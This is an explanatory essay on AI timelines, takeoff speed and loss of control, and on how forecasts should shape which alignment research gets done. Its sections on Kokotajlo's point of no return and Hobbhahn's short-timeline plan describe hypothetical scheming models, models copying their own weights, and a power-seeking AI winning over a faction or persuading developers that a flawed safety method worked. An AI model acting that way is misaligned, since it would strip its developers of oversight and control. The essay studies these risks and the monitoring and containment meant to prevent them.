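# How AI timelines and takeoff speed bear on alignment research, and whether a slow takeoff would keep AI under control

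## What timelines, takeoff speed and loss of control mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI use both ideas to plan alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of that research takes many years to produce useful results, so the number of years remaining matters. The speed of takeoff also matters because it affects how long people have to find and correct mistakes once AI is about as capable as they are.

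A takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. One possible route between them is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI.

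### Arrival, duration and smoothness

People often conflate three questions: when AGI will arrive, how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence, and whether that transition will be smooth. The answers can vary independently.

A forecast of when AI will arrive means little until the forecaster names the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the economy put such machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording the question while keeping the definition can shift estimates by another ten to fifteen years. Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people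 with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely.

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate forecast from when it starts. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers only the time until AI can do AI research. Its author calls that period a timeline and does not model the takeoff, the later period up to superintelligence. A takeoff that lasts years counts as slow and one that lasts months or less counts as fast, unless a writer draws the line elsewhere, as several do.

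A takeoff is smooth, or continuous, if AI capability grows without sudden jumps. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", since people can extrapolate from current trends only if progress is continuous.

A takeoff can be continuous and still short. A comment under the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose that developers can reach superintelligence just by training ever larger models, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations, while superintelligence takes 10^34. Both figures are enormous, so the timeline is long. But superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing as the first transformative AI, and developers might get from one to the other in a year, with each model only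 a little better than the last.

The opposite case is a long takeoff with a jump in it. Suppose AGI arrives and governments then forbid larger training runs for six years, while factories keep making chips. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs the thinking of the AI company OpenAI, points out that such a ban creates an overhang, meaning unused computing power or known methods that would let capability jump once someone uses them. When the ban ends, a developer uses the idle chips to train one huge model, and capability jumps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sorted the possible futures into a grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. The grid doesn't distinguish continuous from discontinuous takeoff, but the essay adds the word "continuous" because its authors think Altman probably means it.

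### How to measure the speed of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed in clock time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on a chapter of the book, takeoff starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and ends when a machine is radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The labels are hard to apply because the start and end points are vague. AI Impacts, a research group, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "are generally ambiguous".

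In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts, because output also doubles over any four years that contain a one-year doubling. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. A slow takeoff therefore includes a stage when the economy is growing several times faster than it does now but is not yet doubling within a year. Christiano expects such a stage because weaker AI, which comes first, should already be very useful.

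*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can give an odd result when AI starts from a small share of the economy. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year while everything else stays constant. If total output starts at 100, it is 103 after one year, 115 after two, 163 after three and 355 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier period, so Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout.

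A more recent method is to name concrete milestones and count the time between them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from a forecasting group, has these as its main steps:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI developer's programming and replace its entire coding staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, express this as a choice: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their median dates for it run from November 2027 to January 2030.
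- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all the research as well. It matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
- Superintelligence comes last, with a numerical definition: its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

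Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance in December 2025 that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Intervals like these avoid the delays of economic statistics, but their length depends on which milestone the forecaster counts from. Lifland counts from when AI can replace programmers, which may be well before it can do everything else people do. METR counts from a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, so its takeoff would be shorter for the same course of events. The later milestones also involve some guesswork, and the AI Futures Project calls its translation from skill at AI research into general ability "very rough".

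### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

If superintelligence arrived two years after AGI, the takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, but slow if "slow" means taking years. By Christiano's test it could be slow or fast, depending on how quickly the economy grew before and during those two years.

The term "slow takeoff" also suggests a long wait, which can be the opposite of what its users mean. In Christiano's version, AI that falls short of superintelligence has already transformed the economy by the time superintelligence appears, so AI changes the world earlier than it would in a fast takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* adds that a smooth takeoff may well end at an earlier date, because AI that improves gradually can help build better AI throughout. A sharp takeoff suggests that nobody put AI to serious use in AI development until near the end. Its author worries that policymakers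 who hear "slow" will plan for time they do not have.

A slow takeoff might still last only a few years. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. One commenter under the essay put the Industrial Revolution at about 150 years, so a hundred times the speed would mean a year and a half; another thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind. Tom Davidson's forecast is similar. It measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson's best guess is that this takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. The model's median time for that increase is three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson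 on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer, and compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Proposed replacements include "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", and "long" and "short", but these still use a single word in place of a number. Another commenter on the essay observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. That commenter usually states where the period begins, where it ends and how long it might take, which is clumsier but hard to misread.

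### Loss of control and the point of no return

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that power. Some writers use the phrase more broadly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the literature never establishes what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, a society could lose control of its food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI system had taken charge. In either sense, control comes in degrees, since one group may lose it while another keeps it, and people may lose it only over small matters. Most arguments about takeoff concern the narrower sense.

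The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date forecasters should care about, and that it may come years before any visible takeover. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers who cannot be persuaded of the danger in time are about to build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down, while safety techniques fall further behind. In the last, AI that is good only at persuasion damages public debate too badly for governments or developers to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose their influence over the future over several years rather than on a single day.

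This is why Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities and come after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A power-seeking AI system might only need to win over one political faction, or convince its developers that a defective safety method had worked, and it could do this while still far too expensive for ordinary jobs. The point of no return could then pass before growth sped up. Kokotajlo claims only that output is a noisy indicator of that point, not that the point must come first.

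Kokotajlo cites European colonial history as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as it had been since antiquity. This is the weakest part of the case. A reader replied that growth had visibly accelerated in the leading countries well before the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, for example, annual population growth rose from 0.14% between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the precedent gave less support than it had seemed to. The argument from separate causes and separate delays does not depend on it.

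Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions before the first possible point of no return, rather than by output. On his definition, a slower takeoff has more warning shots (harmful but recoverable AI failures that show people a larger danger), more variety among AI systems, more public alarm, more competing developers and more general upheaval. This definition is hard to quantify, and it partly builds in the benefits that people hope a slow takeoff will bring. If "slow" refers only to time, it is easier to ask whether a takeoff of several years really brings those benefits.

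Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability grows, while control is what people can still do about AI systems at a given moment. People could permanently lose control in the first year of a ten-year takeoff, or remain able to stop the systems throughout a six-month one.

Researchers disagree about three claims concerning timelines and takeoff speed. The first is that forecasts of both should decide which alignment research is worth doing. Its supporters consider leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Some also plan around a hand-off, the point at which AI systems take over alignment research from humans. The second claim is that a slow takeoff is safer because it leaves time to notice and correct failures. Critics answer that takeoff will not be slow, and some people on both sides look to pacing, deliberately limiting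 how fast frontier AI capability grows without necessarily stopping it. The third claim is that the argument over speed misses the question that matters, whether humans keep control, however long the takeoff lasts.

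## The view that forecasts should decide which research is done

The case for planning research around forecasts rests on a calculation of expected value. For each date on which AGI might arrive, a planner estimates how likely that date is, and how much a research agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe if AGI did arrive then. The planner multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

value of an agenda = the sum, over all arrival dates t, of P(t) × R(t)

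P(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at date t. R(t) is a research agenda's leverage at that date, measured here as the percentage points of risk it removes. Other things being equal, the next researcher or grant should go to the agenda with the highest total of P(t) × R(t) over all dates.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. A quick agenda improves the tools developers use on today's systems, so it helps soon but loses value as those systems go out of date. A slow agenda produces nothing for years, then a great deal.

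| | AI arrives in 2 years | in 7 years | in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the quick agenda | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Risk removed by the slow agenda | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Probability, longer forecast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability, shorter forecast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On the longer forecast, the slow agenda is worth more, with 0 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.2 points against 1.2 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 3.4 for the quick one. On the shorter forecast, with the agendas unchanged, the quick one is worth more, by 3.8 points to 1.9.

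The calculation needs the whole range of dates. On the longer forecast, the median arrival time is seven years. A planner who simply assumed a seven-year wait would wrongly choose the quick agenda, because it would score 4 points to the slow agenda's 3. Most of the slow agenda's value comes from the 30% chance of a 20-year wait, which the median leaves out.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about real plans in *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results,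 it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

Both inputs are unreliable. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised an estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and described these guesses as unstable. A research group can't restart a ten-year programme every time a forecast moves that far. Estimates of R(t) are scarcer than estimates of when AI will arrive, because forecasters have paid far less attention to how much anyone could do about it at each date.

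### Planning as if AGI were close

The most detailed attempts to apply this reasoning start from an early arrival date and ask what would help. In *What’s the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn's own median estimate at the time was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, but the argument is that someone should have a plan for such a date even if it has only a 10% chance of being right.

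The plan has two minimum goals. The company must prevent anyone from stealing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and prevent the model itself from copying them elsewhere. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, say tenfold, is not successfully scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn hopes that such an AI could compress a century of human safety research into less than a year, and that the company would use the results to make its next system safe.

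Hobbhahn assumes that alignment research will produce no major breakthroughs in the two or three years available, that researchers will have improved versions of their present tools, that AGI will descend from today's language models, and that governments will sign no major treaties. The first assumption determines much of the ranking, because an agenda that needs a breakthrough before it is useful gets an R(t) of about zero.

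The measures fall into two layers. Hobbhahn considers everything in the first layer essential:

- Developers keep their models' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers should make sure that people can read this text and that it reflects the real reasons for what the model does. Hobbhahn would accept twice the cost for this in ordinary use, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.
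- Automated monitors check the models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception or power-seeking.
- Containment, which the field calls AI control, limits the harm a model could do even if it were hostile.
- Researchers find out when and why models scheme, and which kinds of training remove the behaviour rather than hide it.
- Evaluations, which are tests of what models can do and what they tend to do, show whether the other measures work.
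- Security protects the weights and the company's research secrets.

The second layer also matters but has lower priority than the first. It contains improvements to the training methods companies already use to make models behave well, continued fundamental research, openness about companies' safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. The fundamental research includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and methods for supervising systems more able than their supervisors. Hobbhahn wants both to continue, but thinks working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short.

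Hobbhahn presented the plan as a rough first attempt and pointed out some of its flaws. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay several times as much for readable reasoning. The plan also relies on six defences without showing that they fail in different circumstances, and if they all fail together, they offer little more protection than one. One reader observed that the plan assumes governments will not act in time. A plan built around government action would put more effort into demonstrating dangers to officials and preparing proposals for when they become alarmed. The top item on the list has also weakened since 2025, as frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

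Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that develops containment methods, had described a more general procedure in a 2023 talk. Researchers imagine that a company is about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that it must act now. The company's own AI may cause a disaster, but if the company holds back, a less careful competitor may cause one instead. The researchers work out what a sensible company would do with today's techniques, then ask which research, started now, would most improve that plan.

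Shlegeris expected the basic plan to be fairly obvious. The company would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and would test how its models behave when they seem to have a chance to do serious harm. Shlegeris then sorted research by the reason for thinking it would improve on this:

- Some techniques already work, and a developer would use them tomorrow.
- Some would work whatever future AI turns out to be like.
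- Some studies produce small, deliberate examples of the feared failures, so that other researchers have something real to test their remedies on.
- Some projects are simply cheap and plausible enough to try.
- Some would be extremely valuable if they succeeded, though nobody knows whether they can. Shlegeris put most interpretability research here.

Shlegeris expects that as AGI gets closer, time will run out for big speculative projects and for research that aims at guarantees. Trial and error that takes few resources should become more useful, because researchers will have real failures to practise on.

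In Shlegeris's view, careful thought about the future had perhaps doubled the value of the previous year's research, but the effort could plausibly turn out to be a waste. The method also assumes that the company will behave sensibly, which Shlegeris doubted. After the talk, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years under a plan of this kind, and called that risk unacceptable. Asking what one would do today may also be of little use if AGI is 20 years away and works differently from present systems.

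### How long the main agendas need

Nobody has measured how long alignment agendas take to produce useful results, so any ranking of them by speed is a matter of judgement. That judgement depends largely on whether partial results would help and whether the results would still apply if developers changed how they build AI.

Evaluations bring benefits soonest. A developer that learns that a model can help with a cyberattack can restrict the model the next day. Most existing tests measure ability, but some of the tests Hobbhahn wants are harder to build, such as those that would measure inclinations, like whether a model seeks power when it has the chance, or predict an ability before any model has it. Evaluations also go out of date quickly as new models reach the top scores.

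Reading models' visible reasoning can also become useful within months. The text already exists, and a smaller, cheaper model can check it as it appears. The remaining work is mostly practical, such as collecting good examples of bad behaviour and setting an alert threshold that catches real problems without constant false alarms. But the method works only while models reason in words that people can follow, so it loses most of its value if developers switch to designs that reason in some other form. In the calculation, R(t) is high for early dates and may fall to nearly zero for late ones.

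Research on supervising systems more able than the supervisor, often called scalable oversight, has both quick and slow parts. OpenAI has trained models to point out flaws in other models' answers, and Shlegeris counted this as a technique that developers could use at once. It takes much longer to establish whether such help is still enough when the supervised system knows a great deal that its supervisors do not, and no theorem guarantees that it is. Experiments also start with tasks unlike the real problem. In one well-known study of debate, in which AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, the questions had almost nothing to do with safety. They were a good test of the method, but somebody still has to adapt it to the work that advanced AI will do.

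Interpretability takes longer still, at least in its ambitious form. Researchers can already build simple detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and these take very little compute to run. Hobbhahn includes them in the first layer, under monitoring. A reliable way to identify a model's goals is much further off. Shlegeris said in 2023 that no research on models' internals had yet produced a technique that a developer would use if it had to align AGI within a year. The potential benefit is large, because developers who could read a model's goals directly would not have to infer them from its behaviour.

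A mathematical theory of agents probably needs the most time. Its proponents want to describe how any goal-directed system would reason and act, whatever its design. Developers could not use an incomplete theory, and persuading the engineers who build AI to adopt a complete one could take years more. But its results should last. A monitor built for today's language models probably would not work on AI built on principles nobody has thought of yet, but a theorem about goal-directed systems in general would still apply.

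Evaluations and monitoring therefore resemble the quick agenda in the example, and the theory of agents resembles the slow one. Interpretability and scalable oversight include both kinds of project, so a forecast may be more useful for choosing projects within these fields than for choosing between the fields. Someone who expects AGI in three years could work on detectors that take little compute, and someone who expects it in twenty could try to explain how models represent goals.

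A short timeline favours quick projects only if they would remove some risk. Suppose that the quick agenda in the example removed none if AI arrived in two years. The slow agenda would then be better even on the shorter forecast, by 1.9 points to 1.4. Since neither agenda would help in the two-year case, the choice would depend only on the later dates, however unlikely they were. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues more generally that a researcher who believes that disaster is close, and that nothing available can reduce the risk in time, should still choose the long project. The example may also underestimate the slow agenda by assuming that it would remove no risk if AI arrived in two years, because future AI might be able to finish research that people had only begun, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues.

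### Who does the research in a fast or a slow takeoff

R(t) should count only what an agenda adds to the work others would have done anyway. If a technique removes 4 points of risk but companies would have developed three-quarters of it for their own reasons, a researcher who works on it adds 1 point. Shlegeris argued in 2022 that takeoff speed greatly affects this part of the estimate.

If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today. Companies have little reason to work on it until very late, so people who worry about human extinction do most of the research. They can choose projects the way scientists usually do, by looking for an important technical problem and trying to solve it.

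If takeoff is slow, weaker AI already in use across the economy misbehaves in ways that customers notice, so companies put many people to work on alignment. The people most worried about extinction are a small minority of the field, and they should look for work the majority is likely to leave undone. This requires predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when, which is closer to sociology than to computer science.

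Shlegeris gave the example of using AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. Alignment researchers had proposed elaborate versions of this idea, and Shlegeris had once thought the rest of the industry would never have come up with them. By 2022, Shlegeris expected developers to use the simple versions as a matter of course. On this view, the researchers' main contribution was to work out how far such methods could go and where they would fail.

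One critic replied that a slow takeoff would not make the danger obvious, because companies train their systems until the visible problems go away. When Facebook users disliked a news feed designed to get clicks, the company had a reason to change what the feed rewarded, but no such reason to fix harms that nobody noticed or traced to the feed. Shlegeris answered that people who use AI products every day will notice when those products are slightly misaligned, and that there will probably be warning shots. The critic's objection weakens the prediction that alarm will spread, but it supports the advice about what to work on. If companies reliably fix the faults that customers see and neglect the rest, the worried minority should study the hidden faults.

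Another objection is that a large workforce cannot make up for a late start. If takeoff lasts five years and a necessary piece of research takes six, companies may hire thousands of people and still finish too late, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. New ideas also take time to spread. Geologists argued over continental drift for decades before most of them accepted it, and alignment methods help only if every developer capable of building dangerous AI understands and uses them. Even someone certain of a slow takeoff could therefore have good reason to start slow, fundamental work immediately.

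Industry's contribution might also be less useful than its size suggests. Engineers may learn very little about making AGI safe from the hundreds of small corrections that make a self-driving car drive properly. Shlegeris's claim is also hard to check against the present, because people disagree about what alignment research is. People with no particular fear of extinction already do most of it under a broad definition, but very little of it if the definition covers only work meant to apply to superintelligence.

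### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Many people who accept the calculation also think that leverage is higher for early dates, mainly because few people work on the problem now. If AGI arrives in two years, those few will have done most of the work on the problem, so each of them matters a lot. Governments and companies will have had time to join in if it arrives in twenty.

Planning research is also easier if AGI is expected soon. Researchers can guess which companies would build AGI in 2028, roughly how they would build it, and who would be in government. Supporters add that AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early, so there is more risk to reduce. They also argue that preparing too early is a less serious mistake than preparing too late, since people who expected AGI too soon can turn to longer projects later.

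Another argument for focusing first on early AGI does not depend on leverage. Suppose that 500 people can work on AI safety, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If AGI has not arrived after ten years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. To give the two cases equal effort, they would have to spend the entire first decade on the earlier one. The argument fails for projects that need the full twenty years, because starting them ten years late would leave too little time to finish.

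Trevor Levin, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), shows in *Timelines to what?* how much the weighting can matter. Levin considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that would start in January 2027 and make someone 40% more effective in each later year up to 2036. If the person plans around a single arrival date at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree would achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

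Levin then replaces the date with an estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen. Greenblatt had roughly endorsed putting 15% of the total importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. The degree makes no difference after 2036, so only the first three periods matter. Without the degree, the person's work covers 60 points of importance. With it, the person misses the first 15 and covers the other 45 at 1.4 times the effect, for a total of 63, which is slightly better.

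Finally, Levin triples the weight of the period before 2029, because it is neglected and easier to aim work at, and cuts the weight of the period after 2036 to a third. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the degree now loses with a score of about 60 to 87. Levin crudely adapted the multipliers from an internal survey with a slightly different question, and admits they may be "totally wrong". But with these figures, any multiplier above 1.2 for the period before 2029 is enough to reverse the answer.

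This extra weight belongs inside R(t), and a planner should apply it only once. Levin needs a multiplier because the example assumes that a year of work is equally effective at any date. A planner who has already allowed for neglectedness when estimating how much risk an agenda removes would exaggerate the case for short timelines by also multiplying by three. In the invented example at the start, the quick agenda would overtake the slow one on the longer forecast if it removed about 6.7 points in the two-year case instead of 4.

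In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue against automatically giving short timelines extra weight. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept the argument from neglectedness, but point out that longer timelines give people concerned about AI more time to learn and build up resources. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower takeoff, which they think is more likely on longer timelines, might also let donors pay for large amounts of AI labour that people can still control.

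Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future it preserves. The calculation therefore needs another term, V(t), for how good the future would be if AI arrived at date t and did not take over. Taylor and MacAskill estimate this as the chance of clearing four hurdles. Taylor's figures for the 2027 and 2035 cases are:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
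| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% | 96% |
| giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% |
| avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% |
| clearing all four (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 |

On these figures, a future without an AI takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. MacAskill separately estimates the difference at 54%. Removing 1 percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Both authors expect this value to be lower if AI arrives in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because they think China is more likely to lead AI development by then and that this would make extreme concentration of power more likely.

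These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Taylor describes several of them as guesses, and the two authors differ widely on some. For the third hurdle in 2027, Taylor's figure is 57% and MacAskill's is 16%. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline ahead. There is still reason to include V, because people who compare timelines only by how much takeover risk they could remove leave out something that may differ from one timeline to another.

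On alignment research, the two sides disagree less than the note's title suggests. Forethought still recommends that experienced researchers who can start immediately concentrate on short timelines, because they can probably remove enough extra risk there to outweigh the difference in V. It advises donors to look closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. It tentatively advises people who aim to improve the future if AI does not take over to plan for dates around 2045, because their work matters only if a takeover is avoided, which Forethought thinks is more likely when AI arrives late.

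Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, agreed that work on short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but recommended a balanced portfolio. On this view, individuals can specialise. An engineer inside an AI company might plan for the next two years while a doctoral student plans for the next fifteen, even if they make the same forecasts.

It is unclear whether the field as a whole already leans too far one way. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, and that they undervalue work that takes five years or more. Levin is not sure that the field's current allocation is far from what the leverage-weighted figures imply. Neither counts how much effort currently goes to each timeline, and without that count it is hard to tell which timelines are neglected.

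## The view that timelines barely matter to the choice of research

Two independent arguments support the view that researchers can mostly ignore timelines when choosing what to work on. One is that developers could quickly put the best available alignment idea into use, so researchers should keep looking for better ideas until shortly before takeoff. The other is that AI systems will be able to finish research that people have only begun.

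### Wentworth's argument from quick deployment

John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, starts from an estimate of how long it takes to use an idea once somebody has it. At any given time, Wentworth thinks, it would take about 18 months to implement the best current alignment idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. If takeoff is further away than that, researchers should spend their time improving their understanding of the problem. That need not mean theory, since experiments and engineering may be the best way to learn. Training new researchers takes longer to pay off, so for hiring and mentoring Wentworth sets the threshold at about five years. These thresholds imply the following choices:

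| Decision | Takeoff within 18 months | Takeoff in 18 months to 5 years | Takeoff in 10, 30 or 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Implement, test and deploy the best existing idea | Improve basic understanding and look for better ideas | The same as for 18 months to 5 years |
| Recruitment | Hire experienced people who can make progress now | Hire experienced people who can make progress now | Recruit brilliant beginners who need three to five years of study |
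| Mentoring | Only what pays off quickly | Only what pays off quickly | Invest heavily |

Wentworth argues that none of these choices depends on whether takeoff is 10 years away or 100, although he accepts that the difference may matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival. Even large changes in forecasts should therefore have little effect on research. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, reports that over a five-year period the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. A researcher who followed Wentworth's rule would have kept the same research programme throughout, and changed how they hired only at the end.

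The 18-month figure is a rule of thumb. Wentworth says that complicated software projects generally take that long unless the engineers run into an unsolved research problem or have bad managers, and suspects that the true figure is under six months. A commenter asked what would follow if deployment took five years. Wentworth would then care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but would still mostly not care about the difference between 30 and 100. The conclusion about distant dates therefore holds even if deployment takes much longer than estimated. The estimate leaves out the time needed to persuade every important developer to adopt a method, which could be longer than the engineering.

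Someone could accept all of Wentworth's premises and still conclude that timelines now matter. In 2022, Wentworth accepted that timelines matter if there is a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but observed that most forecasters were very confident there was not. Greenblatt recently estimated an almost 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, about two years away. That is close to Wentworth's threshold for research and well inside the threshold for hiring.

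*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, had already drawn that conclusion from a shorter forecast. It mostly agreed with the premises but forecast AGI within about 15 years, possibly within five, and put the chance of runaway self-improvement in the first five years at roughly 5%. On that forecast, mentoring is worth less, and so is research that needs many consecutive years of work. The reply proposed building a secure environment for testing dangerous models. Researchers would need one eventually, so they would lose nothing by building it too early.

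Wentworth also assumes that foundational research is useful before it is finished. One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted this, arguing that some projects, such as defining what an agent is, may be very useful in the end but of little use before then, while better ways of confining an AI might gain a few weeks right away. Similarly, the commenter said, a self-driving car company that wants an impressive demonstration soon will rely on detailed maps and special road markings, while one that wants a car that can drive anywhere will work on more general learning methods. Wentworth called this a crux, and replied that the foundational problems that matter are bottlenecks for many approaches, so progress on any of them should open up new strategies long before the theory is complete. If that is right, the slow agenda in the previous section's example would remove some risk even in the two-year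 case.

Wentworth's own research so far gives little support to the claim that foundational research pays off early. It concerns natural abstraction, the idea that some high-level concepts suit the world so well that very different minds will arrive at them. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly destroy almost all information about their earlier motion, so any observer, human or not, is left with the same few useful quantities, such as energy, volume and the number of molecules. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), an annual account of this work, reports theorems about which information survives in such systems, but describes the search for the next step as wide open. One reader thought progress had fallen short of Wentworth's earlier expectations. The work may yet help many approaches.

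### Nesov's argument from unfinished work

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that agendas people might need decades to finish are still worth working on even if AI arrives soon. Once AI can do alignment research, people can direct it better in areas they have already begun to understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which problems are worth solving. Nesov thinks this matters most for the theory of agents and for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Containment and the interpretability of language models are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

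The argument works only if there is a period when AI can do this research and people can still direct it. Some readers of Nesov's essay objected that an AI able to give that much help would also have goals of its own, and that nobody should trust it. Another reader replied that existing systems are useful without being very independent. This is a fair answer for routine work, but finishing a theory of agents may take a much more capable system than any people have used safely so far.

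Somebody must also choose to have AI work on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the comments that if a company's leaders do not respect a line of research, their AI workforce is unlikely to pursue it. Researchers with a long-term agenda should therefore work on their credibility as well as the research itself. Wentworth disagreed, because several companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and outside researchers can use those models for whatever they like. Others answered that companies will keep most of their computing power once AI speeds up research, and may stop selling their best models. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with a model as far behind the best as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. If so, outsiders would get the least help from AI during the fastest part of takeoff, when Nesov's plan depends on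 it most.

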